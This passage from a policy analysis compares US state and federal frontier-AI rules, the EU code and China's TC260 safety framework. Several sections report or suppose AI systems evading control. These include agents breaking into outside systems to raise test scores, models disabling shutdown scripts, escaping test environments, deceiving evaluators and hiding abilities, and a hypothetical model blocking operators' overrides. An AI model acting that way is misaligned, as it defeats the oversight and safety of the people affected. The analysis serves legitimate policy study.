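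New York's law provides for the most state supervision. Large developers need a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there, and face a penalty of $1,000 a day if they fail to file one. They also pay the running costs of a new office that can make rules and consider further reporting requirements. But CSIS notes that legislators removed the bill's whistleblower protections, whereas California and Illinois protect employees who report serious dangers.

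Illinois is the only one of the three to require an outside check. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has deviated, and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The statute also delays the duty to publish a framework until 2028, although MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the audits as the part of the law that starts late.

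An Illinois audit tests whether a company has complied with the law's section on frameworks and transparency, not whether the company chose safe thresholds. A developer could therefore pass every year with a framework that most biosecurity experts would consider reckless.

California does not require companies to have their AI audited, but it has begun to regulate auditors. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which lets the state designate "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may conduct a covered audit in California without registering. A covered audit assesses the controls a company needs to comply with any state law, so many of these audits may concern privacy or discrimination. An audit may reduce a company's liability if its AI causes harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation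 Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued that the public cannot expect industry to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because California would have its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both bills. On 18 September Newsom ordered agencies to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raises the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier AI companies and developing a government-verified "kill switch", which would revive one of the most controversial ideas in SB 1047.

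### Comparing the states' thresholds with the EU's

CSIS finds that US state laws and the EU's rules regulate models in similar ways but differ in scope. Both require developers to write a safety framework, assess and mitigate risks, and disclose some of the results. But the states define catastrophe by casualties and property damage, while the EU also counts serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to the environment. CSIS concludes that the EU's rules cover a broader range of models, risks and harms than those of any state so far.

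The conclusion is right, but CSIS supports it by comparing the states' definition of catastrophic risk, which determines what a company must assess in advance, with the EU's list of serious incidents, which determines what it must report afterwards. Catastrophic risk is better compared with the EU's "systemic risk", which has no numerical threshold, and serious incidents with the states' critical safety incidents, which can involve a single death. The EU is broader on both counts, but the gap in reporting is smaller than a contrast between one death and more than 50 suggests.

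In a hypothetical case, a grid operator uses a frontier model to help balance supply and demand, and the model makes a bad decision that leaves a whole region without power for 18 hours. Ten people who depend on medical equipment at home die, another 25 people are seriously injured, and property damage comes to $300 million. The developer is large, and its model is above both the American and the European compute thresholds.

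If an AI model made a mistake while doing its job under supervision, and the mistake caused 35 casualties and $300 million in damage, the developer would probably have nothing to report under California's SB 53. Both figures are too low to count as a catastrophe, and the model would have done none of the three things listed in the law's definition. The result would be the same if 60 people had died, because the statute does not treat an ordinary error as catastrophic at any scale.

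If the operators in this example had seen the mistake and tried to override the model, but it had blocked their commands so that it could finish its task, the incident would count as loss of control that causes death. The developer would then have to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, even if it had caused one injury rather than ten deaths. New York and Illinois would require the report within 72 hours.

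In the EU, the developer must report both versions, because the deaths alone make the blackout a serious incident. A signatory of the Code has ten days to report a death. The two-day deadline for irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure may not apply, because engineers fully repair the failure after 18 hours. In that case, the ten-day deadline would apply.

The same difference affects what a developer must examine before release. A company that follows the EU's Code should consider whether its model's errors could bring down a power grid, since that is a foreseeable threat to public safety. SB 53 requires the company to consider a grid failure only if the model might evade control, attack the grid without human oversight or commit one of the listed crimes, and only if more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage could foreseeably follow. The state laws focus on weapons and systems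 that escape control, and mostly exclude large accidents caused by ordinary model errors.

### A small share of state AI legislation

States have introduced hundreds of AI bills in the past few years, according to CSIS, which analyses six on frontier models: SB 1047, the three enacted statutes, and pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. If "hundreds" means at least 200, these six make up at most 3% of the total. This figure is rough because CSIS gives no exact total and does not present the six as a complete list, but it would take dozens more frontier bills to raise the share much.

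Enacted laws in California show a similar pattern. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) counts more than a dozen AI laws from 2025. Only SB 53 is aimed at catastrophic risk, so such laws make up less than a tenth of the total even in the state that has led US regulation of AI. Other California laws deal with deepfakes, watermarks, children's safety online and automated decisions.

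The share of bills is a poor measure of how much the laws affect developers, though, because it gives every bill the same weight. As Crowell & Moring point out, the statutes apply to any developer whose models people in the three states can use, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world. Unless Congress pre-empts state law, as the Trump administration wants, one California statute can govern more of the frontier industry than fifty bills on deepfakes.

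### Are the laws too thin?

*Simple summary of AI Safety laws*, a briefing for British politicians from the campaign group PauseAI UK, objects that developers write their own protocols and run their own evaluations, that the American penalties are small, and that no public body can halt a release. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California would have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and its attorney general's suspicions to enforce SB 53.

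The fines are small relative to large developers' revenue, which supports the complaint about them. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold for counting as large, and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion. The EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $600 million for the second developer. A developer could be fined for each of several violations, but it would take 600 penalties of $1 million to reach that amount.

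Developers also have an incentive to promise little in their frameworks, because they write the frameworks themselves and can be penalized for breaking them. None of the statutes sets the danger thresholds, and a developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Supporters reply that SB 53 is a critical first step, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, which also reports that Newsom called it a blueprint for other states. I think the better reply is that the laws give legal force to promises companies were already making. Major developers had published safety frameworks voluntarily before 2025. SB 53 makes it a violation for a large developer to fail to follow its framework or to make a materially misleading statement about it. If a company weakens its framework, journalists and rival firms can see the change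 and read the reasons.

The reliance on whistleblowers is also partly deliberate. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. If one of them shows that a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. PauseAI UK's briefing accepts that incident reports may also provide evidence in negligence cases, where damages could be far larger than the statutory fines.

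Both critiques predate Illinois's law, which answers part of the complaint about enforcement by requiring audits that give the attorney general an annual outside report to start from. The audit requirement also seems to have lost the bill little support, since the Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. That is some evidence that states can pass more than the lightest disclosure rules, although CSIS is right that the most demanding bills have all failed so far.

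The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model, but none of the three state laws includes a comparable power. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators first passed would have let the attorney general ask a court to block a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended Act lets the attorney general seek only civil penalties.

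## US federal policy on extreme AI risks since 2023

Federal policy on extreme AI risks consists mostly of executive documents, which a president can issue without Congress and a successor can quickly revoke. As of 4 October 2026, Congress had passed no law that broadly regulates the use or development of AI, according to KIOS's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). An executive order can bind companies only if it uses a power that Congress has already granted. As a result, most of the federal documents recommend voluntary measures that California law requires developers to take.

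### Executive Order 14110 and its revocation

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), runs to 36 pages, and much of it concerns discrimination, workers, privacy and other everyday policy. Extreme risk appears most clearly in the definition of a "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of how a model might do so:

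- "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" for non-experts to design, make or use CBRN weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically;
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

California's definition of catastrophic risk later covered much the same ground.

The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, to have the Department of Commerce require reports from companies that were developing models that met this definition, or intended to. Companies had to describe their training runs and how they protected them, who held the model's weights, and how the model performed in adversarial tests. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure the states later adopted,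 or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. An American model with the same training compute as the Rotterdam company's would have fallen below the general threshold, but if it had been trained mainly on DNA sequences, it would have exceeded the biological one by a factor of 180.

Nobody could use the reporting duty to stop a release. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

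Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back as president, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), which required officials to review all policies, regulations and other actions that agencies had taken under the old order. The revocation removed the basis for the reporting duty, while what happened to the agencies' other work depended on the review.

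### Weapons and control in the AI Action Plan

The administration set out its own approach in July 2025 in *Winning the Race* (hosted by AGORA as U.S. government, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Most of the plan is about building data centres, removing regulation and exporting American technology, but several passages deal with extreme risks.

The plan warns that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It assigns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, to test frontier models for these risks.

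The biosecurity passage in Trump's plan is about DNA synthesis, because a person who designs a pathogen with a model's help still has to obtain the genetic material. Biden's order had already required laboratories with federal research funding to buy from suppliers that screen their orders. Trump's plan keeps this requirement and proposes enforcing it "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", which makes it stricter than Biden's policy, at least as written.

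The plan also says that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood". It recommends a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), control and robustness. The reason it gives concerns reliability: unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other settings "where lives are at stake". The research might well help to prevent loss of control, but unlike Biden's order, the plan does not present it as protection against a model that deceives its operators.

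On cyber risk, the plan recommends a centre where companies and agencies can share information about AI threats to critical infrastructure. None of these passages binds developers. AGORA labels the plan "enacted" and describes it as applying mainly to the government.

### Federal pre-emption of state laws

Pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law. If Congress overrode the states' frontier AI laws without replacing them, the only statutory duties in the US aimed at catastrophic risk would disappear.

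An early attempt to block state AI regulation failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium from a budget bill. In December, Trump pursued part of the same goal without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It opens by accusing Biden of an "attempt to paralyze this industry". The order directs the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. It also threatens to withhold some federal broadband funding from states that keep such laws.

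The order alone cannot repeal a state law. California's SB 53 took effect three weeks later, and New York and Illinois have since completed their own laws.

In March 2026 the White House (2026) published a framework for federal legislation, which recommends that Congress pre-empt state AI laws that place undue burdens on companies. It advises against creating a new AI regulator. The recommendation closest to catastrophic risk is that national security agencies should have enough technical expertise to understand what frontier models can do. AGORA's copy, collected in July, lists the framework as proposed, not enacted.

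### The cyber order of June 2026

That spring, the White House had to respond after Anthropic's model Mythos proved able to carry out cyberattacks (Hindustan Times, *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*). Anthropic limited access to a small group of trusted partners, then added another 150 organisations by early June (Fortune, 2026).

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which creates a procedure for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency designates these models. Under a voluntary framework, a developer can then give the government access to a designated model for up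 to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners, and the developer and the government can choose those partners together.

The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Developers may therefore decline to take part, and the government gains no power to delay a release. The order's binding instructions apply to agencies, such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had 30 days to issue directives on protecting civilian federal systems.

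The order also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This probably does little about incidents like the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, because the main federal hacking statute, which the order cites, generally requires intentional access. If an agent breaks in without being instructed to, it is hard to say who intended the intrusion.

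Trump's June 2026 order restores only part of the safety review he had abolished 17 months earlier, though PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes it as a full return. The order again gives the government early access to some models, but developers take part voluntarily and the tests cover only cyber capabilities. Biden's order required companies to report and also covered biological weapons and evasion of human control.

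A national security memorandum followed within a week. It directed agencies to adopt AI faster and to protect frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Protecting a model from theft reduces the risk that a hostile state or terrorist group obtains it, but does not prevent the model from causing harm while its owner is running it.

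### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

After the summer's incidents, the administration turned to a written promise from the companies. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

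The one-page document commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The first layer, which contains the language on extreme risk, requires companies to monitor capabilities and alignment in areas like "cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The second phrase describes almost exactly what the OpenAI and Anthropic agents did, and it brought unintended behaviour by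 AI systems back into a White House document.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it is not legally enforceable and does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Illinois's audit requirement, by contrast, will be legally binding.

The accord could nevertheless acquire legal force, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. The firm's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that regulators or private parties could sue a signatory for deceptive practices if it broke its public commitments. The securities regulator could also act against a listed company if the breach made its statements to investors materially misleading. The accord itself says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. These routes are slow, and they would more readily punish a company for a false promise than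 for a dangerous model.

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Trump said the group would "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", which puts competition ahead of safety.

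The Force's charter puts more emphasis on risk than the announcement did. It directs the group to review AI-related risks and how companies now report breaches, hacks and other incidents, and to recommend how agencies could respond better "under existing authorities", in the words of Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. The Force can therefore recommend better use of current law, but it imposes no duty on developers. Clayton said the group would have 120 days to report. If that period began with the announcement, the report is due around the start of February 2027.

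In November the White House also replaced the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, who had implemented the June order. Patches for vulnerabilities that AI had found had caused outages at banks, airlines and federal agencies. Around the same time, senators questioned the nominee to lead CISA about proposed cuts to the agency's budget and staff. The June order gives CISA several tasks, so the cuts would weaken the government's capacity to address the one extreme risk that the order covers.

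### The dialogue with China

The United States and China agreed in late September 2026 to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House named the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November. The channel could be useful if, for example, an American company's AI agent entered a Chinese power grid by accident and Beijing took it for an attack. But much depends on whether the two sides define an "incident" and who answers at each end, as the investor Stephen Wu says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

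Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in early November that the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Two results bear on extreme risk:

- Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him. This goes further than the understanding that Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.
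- Trump said that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Neither statement is a treaty or binds an AI developer, but Trump's change of tone was abrupt. On 29 September, days after the two governments announced the dialogue, he had said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI. He now cited the possibility that the technology "may be too super" as a reason for guardrails. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

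### Bills in Congress

In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review the most capable models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks before release. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further than any existing state law. Developers would have to put advanced models through a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them, or face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill lists loss of control among the risks the programme would examine. The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft of June 2026, contains no such duties.

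The Hawley–Blumenthal bill had not become law when Clayton took charge of the Force in October. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and must be reintroduced. Democrats take control of Congress the same month. They have accused the administration of being too deferential to technology companies, so federal bills on frontier models may get further than they have so far, although Trump could veto them.

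### Did attention fall, or did it get a new name?

Official titles changed sharply after January 2025. Biden's order had "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" in its title, and his *National Security Memorandum on AI* of October 2024 had "Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness". Trump's June 2026 order has "Innovation and Security". The word "safety" appears nowhere in the June order, although the order set up classified tests of dangerous capabilities. Counting uses of the word could therefore understate the federal government's attention to dangerous AI.

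Counting "security" instead creates a different error, because eight of the 12 times the word appears on its own in the June order, including the title, are in the names of officials, agencies or systems, such as the Secretary of Homeland Security. "Safety" is an unreliable measure for 2023 too, since Biden's order also uses it for matters such as health care and the workplace. "Safety" reappeared in September 2026, when the accord's signatories agreed to work on standards "to improve the safety of their systems".

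Since 29 September, Executive Order 14434 has told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. This also complicates keyword searches for extreme risk, because researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. Arnold & Porter explain that, for now, the new term has the existing statutory meaning of artificial intelligence. Amar Ujala's *एआई की जगह ‘सुपर इंटेलिजेंस’* (2026) reports that the US immigration enforcement agency has begun to write of "SI-powered" surveillance technology in its tenders, which a keyword search could count as concern about human extinction.

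Reading the provisions gives a better comparison.

| Document | CBRN | Cyberattacks | Human control | Duty on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Yes | Yes | Evasion of control by deception | Reports to Commerce |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Yes | Yes | Research on control, for reliability | None |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | No | Yes | No | None |
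| White House Accord (September 2026) | Biological and chemical | Yes | Alignment and unintended access to systems | None |

The argument that the administration renamed federal work on extreme AI risks without giving them less attention relies mainly on its policies on weapons and cyber risk. In the Action Plan, it kept the testing of models for CBRN and cyber dangers and called for stricter screening of DNA orders. The June order then gave cyber testing to agencies with much more cyber expertise than the Commerce Department. On this view, the administration objected to the word "safety", which it associated with regulation and political bias, but continued much of the underlying work.

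The argument that attention fell is based on changes to developers' legal duties and to how the White House treats the risk of AI evading human control. Trump removed the only federal requirement that developers report on their most dangerous models, and the administration has not replaced it. A change of vocabulary cannot explain that loss. He has also tried to override the states that introduced duties of their own. The June order left out the risk of AI evading human control, which returned to a White House document only after AI agents had broken into real systems.

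Judged by the policies' provisions, the renaming account is largely right about cyber risk and partly right about biological weapons, which the Action Plan and the accord still covered but the June order left out. It fits loss of control poorly, because that risk received less attention and then regained some in a voluntary document. Enforcement fell, but from a low level, because Commerce had never completed its reporting rule. The revival in 2026 looks more like a response to Mythos and the summer's incidents than the continuation of a steady policy, so another incident, or a long period without one, could change federal attention again.

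## Loss of control in China's AI Safety Governance Framework

China's standards committee TC260 has included the risk of AI evading human control in all three versions of its AI Safety Governance Framework and has described it more concretely over time. In White House policy documents, by contrast, the risk disappeared and later returned. Version 1.0 of the framework came out in September 2024, version 2.0 a year later and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Version 3.0 was still current in December 2026.

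### From a remote possibility to reported behaviour

According to *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), TC260 released the framework to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of Chinese proposals for international cooperation. This English edition comes from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The drafters wrote that they could not rule out future AI acquiring resources on its own, replicating itself and seeking power. The Straits Times includes the passage in its account of how Chinese policymakers have been preparing for risks that American researchers warned about in 2026.

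The framework included the most extreme idea from the start, since an AI that seeks power could bring about the worst outcomes on Apollo Research's scale. But "could not rule out" is a weak claim, and the passage does not explain how a system would go from answering questions to seeking power.

Version 2.0 added a partial explanation, the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. Testers can catch a problem while it is small if capabilities rise gradually, but after a sudden leap, safeguards that worked for one model might fail without warning for its successor. Version 2.0 also added a principle called "trusted application and preventing loss of control", and Sheehan and Singer report that a new appendix on trustworthy AI put human control at the top of its list. The appendix recommended that people keep the final decision at critical stages. For "extreme situations", Version 2.0 suggested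 circuit breakers and one-click control.

The same version uses "loss of control" in a different sense in a passage on "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". There, the Framework warns that extremists and terrorists could obtain dangerous knowledge through a model, including one that looks up documents as it answers. One of its countermeasures is to keep sensitive material out of training data, which would do little about documents that a model retrieves later. A search for "loss of control" would return this passage, but it belongs under a different catastrophic risk.

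Version 3.0's list of weaknesses in present models includes some behaviour that version 1.0 placed in the future. Section 2.1.1(d) of TC260's Chinese text, headed "behaviour departs from expectations", describes models that break rules to complete a task, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and bypass safeguards. Such models may even deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A box beside the entry lists reported cases of models disabling shutdown scripts and escaping from test environments. One case, in which a model broke into a real outside system to improve its test score, is probably the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face two months earlier.

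These cases also raise doubts about the one-click control in version 2.0, which would not work if the model could rewrite the script that the click triggers. The control would have to be somewhere the model cannot reach. Version 3.0 acknowledges this difficulty and says that such behaviour challenges people's ability to control a model, interrupt it and evaluate its safety.

Wen Yuheng, an AI law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, gave a simpler history in a television interview carried by 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He said version 1.0 concentrated on risks inside the technology and in its use, version 2.0 added wider effects on jobs and ethics, and version 3.0 turned to agents because models had begun to carry out tasks. This fairly describes the overall emphasis, but it leaves out version 1.0's passage on AI seeking power. The framework's treatment of loss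 of control changed mainly in its evidence, because by 2026 the drafters could cite incidents.

### Loss of control at several scales

Version 3.0 deals with loss of control in several places, and the scale of the harm varies a great deal between them.

In its preface, the AI Safety Governance Framework raises its broadest concern, that AI might outrun human foresight and control. It says AI has "already" begun to show a self-accelerating trend, in which models optimise themselves and improve recursively, with each improvement helping to produce the next. In response, the Framework asks only for "attention and vigilance".

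The call for shared norms on catastrophic risk is similarly modest. The AI Safety Governance Framework proposes to "actively study" such norms, in one clause of a long opening sentence on governance. The same sentence makes promoting innovation the "first priority" and preventing and resolving safety risks the starting point and goal of governance.

Principle 1.1 is firmer, since it calls for timely measures against risks to human survival and development. These risks come last in a list, after harm to the public's lawful rights, the public interest and national security. Under the principle, regulators should also be tolerant of AI research and leave room for trial and error through "sandboxes", which are controlled settings for testing new technology.

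Principle 1.5 keeps the title introduced in version 2.0. It calls for stronger prevention of "prominent risks such as agents' behaviour getting out of control", and recommends laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response so that AI always remains under human control. The principle covers both misbehaving software agents and the control of AI in general, but sets no threshold between the two.

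Section 2.2.3, on cyberattacks, explains most clearly how a small failure could become a large one. It describes an agent that starts with a legitimate task, breaks a rule, forms an intention to attack on its own and carries out the attack. In severe cases, the section says, this could cause large-scale security incidents without warning. A second box explains that agents can now use networks, run programs and change files, so faulty reasoning can turn directly into real actions if the model's constraints, isolation and live monitoring are all too weak.

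Suppose a logistics company tells an agent to cut delivery times. The agent works out that a port's booking system is the bottleneck, finds a flaw in it and moves the company's containers to the front of the queue. Nobody asked for an attack, and no criminal is involved. If thousands of copies do the same at many ports, they disrupt world trade. California's law counts an attack without human oversight as a catastrophic risk only above its thresholds for casualties and damage, whereas TC260 includes it whatever its size. Section 2.2.3 also covers people who direct AI in an attack, whom the American definition probably leaves out.

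The AI Safety Governance Framework puts the full escape of AI from human control in its third group of risks, called "derivative" and also, in the English contents page, "secondary". In the introduction to the risk list, it comes after effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethics, as something that "may even" occur. This group takes up about two of the 11 or so pages of risk classification in the Chinese text, and the technical countermeasures for it take up about one page.

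### Grades, agents and tests

TC260 sets priorities mainly through a system of risk grades. The grades depend on where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it (Principle 1.2). There are five grades, with detailed rules for each industry to follow, according to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews.

This is quite different from the American and European approach of first picking out models by their training compute. A hospital's diagnostic tool could get a high grade because of where it is used, even if the model behind it is ordinary. The Chinese approach seems less suited to a very capable model still in its developer's laboratory. Such a model has no customers or sector yet, so it might score highly only on intelligence. Yet several of the incidents in the framework's own boxes happened during testing. The grade would depend on how graders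 combine the three factors, and letting extreme capability override the other two would avoid the problem.

The guidance on agents is much more detailed. Its appendix takes up about nine of the Chinese text's 48 pages. OhmyNews compares its recommendations to managing staff. Under these recommendations, an organisation gives each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, has a person approve high-risk operations, and withdraws an agent's credentials and clears up leftover processes when retiring it.

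These rules would probably work quite well for the logistics agent. It would have no permission to enter the port's system, and a person would have to approve any change to a booking. The rules would work less well against the model in section 2.1.1(d), which acquires permissions nobody gave it. Limits on access can contain an agent that makes mistakes or takes the easiest route, but an agent that looks for ways around the limits also requires outside monitoring and strong isolation. The framework seems to account for this, since both measures appear in the second box.

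The framework's supporters also emphasize testing. Li Yangchun, deputy head of a research institute at the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft version 3.0, told state television that evaluation should combine companies' self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Three layers of testing are better than one, but all three may give the same reassuring result if a model can detect tests and behaves better during them. Tests would therefore have to closely resemble ordinary use, or testers would need some way to examine the model's internal workings.

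### How much of the framework concerns catastrophe

The risk list in version 3.0 starts with defects in the technology and then covers its uses. The first 28 entries, in sections 2.1.1 to 2.2.3, cover seven subjects. The last column counts entries that describe AI acting outside its instructions, large cyberattacks or failures that spread through whole systems.

| Subject | Entries | Bearing on catastrophe |
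|---|---|---|
| Models | 4 | 1 |
| Algorithms | 3 | 0 |
| Data | 7 | 0 |
| Computing infrastructure, components and supply | 3 | 0 |
| Agents | 4 | 0 |
| Robots and other AI with a physical body | 4 | 1 |
| Cyberattacks | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 28 | 5 |

The count of five entries out of 28 (18%) is generous. It includes the entry on groups of robots, where one machine's failure could spread and paralyse a whole system, and an entry on cyber defences that cannot keep up with AI-assisted attacks. If we count only entries where an AI system itself deceives people, resists them or attacks without being told to, two remain (7%), section 2.1.1(d) and the entry on autonomous cyberattacks. Someone might add the entry on agents whose goals an attacker hijacks, but I left it out because the Framework does not connect it to large-scale harm.

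A quarter of the entries concern data problems, including poor labelling, unclear sources, leaks of personal information and false statements about individuals. Bias has its own entry under algorithms and also appears in the entries on training data. One of the three infrastructure entries is an accusation that "individual countries" use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software and services. This entry on trade policy counts the same as the one on models that deceive their evaluators, a possible threat to human control.

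The list also includes subjects that matter particularly to the Chinese state. OhmyNews picks out illegal content that threatens ideological security, "cognitive warfare", personalised feeds that close people off from other views, the loss of cultural diversity, the gap between those with and without access to AI, and pressure on carbon targets. It also reports that the document contains all the disaster risks from the American debate. If those six subjects, weapons of mass destruction and escape from human control each have one entry, the generous count becomes seven of 36, or 19%, almost the same share as before.

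The share given to loss of control has probably not grown much since version 2.0, even though the passages on it have become more specific, because TC260 has added material on many other subjects too. Sheehan and Singer counted nearly thirty risks in version 2.0, while version 3.0 has 28 entries before its list reaches content or society. A researcher who measured attention only by percentages could therefore miss the change from a hypothetical power-seeking AI to documented deception.

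The official publicity had a similar balance. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the internet regulator's data and technology centre, described gaps in current compliance work to state television, naming contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components, weak testing of safety guardrails, and the overlap with data security and personal information. None of the officials and experts quoted in that report mentioned catastrophic risk. Wen discussed agents at length in his interview, but mainly as software whose actions can now affect the physical world.

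### A document without legal force

The framework's legal status is clearer than its priorities. China Daily (2024) reported that the committee called version 1.0 "essential technical guidance". Sheehan and Singer write that version 2.0 is not a binding regulatory document. In the interview about version 3.0, Wen agreed with the broadcaster's description of the framework as guidance and not a mandatory law.

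An editor's note in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributes version 3.0 to "the Chinese government", and Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, does the same for version 2.0. But the official notice carried by Xinhua names TC260 as the issuer of version 3.0, with the internet regulator guiding the work. OhmyNews reports that 26 research institutes, universities and companies were involved. The regulator's role makes the framework more than an expert report, but its recommendations are still not binding.

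A company still has reasons to follow the recommendations. Wen described the framework as a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies when supervising them, and added that consumers may trust a company more if it complies voluntarily. The framework contains no penalties, so a developer that found its new model hiding its abilities during tests would not break any rule in the framework by releasing it. But if the model later caused an accident, the regulator could point out that TC260 had described this behaviour, and the company would have a hard time arguing that nobody could have expected it. Whether the regulator could then punish the company would depend on other Chinese law.

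Recommendations can also turn into standards. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and ten days after version 2.0 it invited organisations to help write a standard on risk grading. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework with the US standards institute NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster. The finished standards they mention are about labelling AI-generated content, so the early evidence for this mostly concerns a familiar subject.

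### Serious concern or expert advice?

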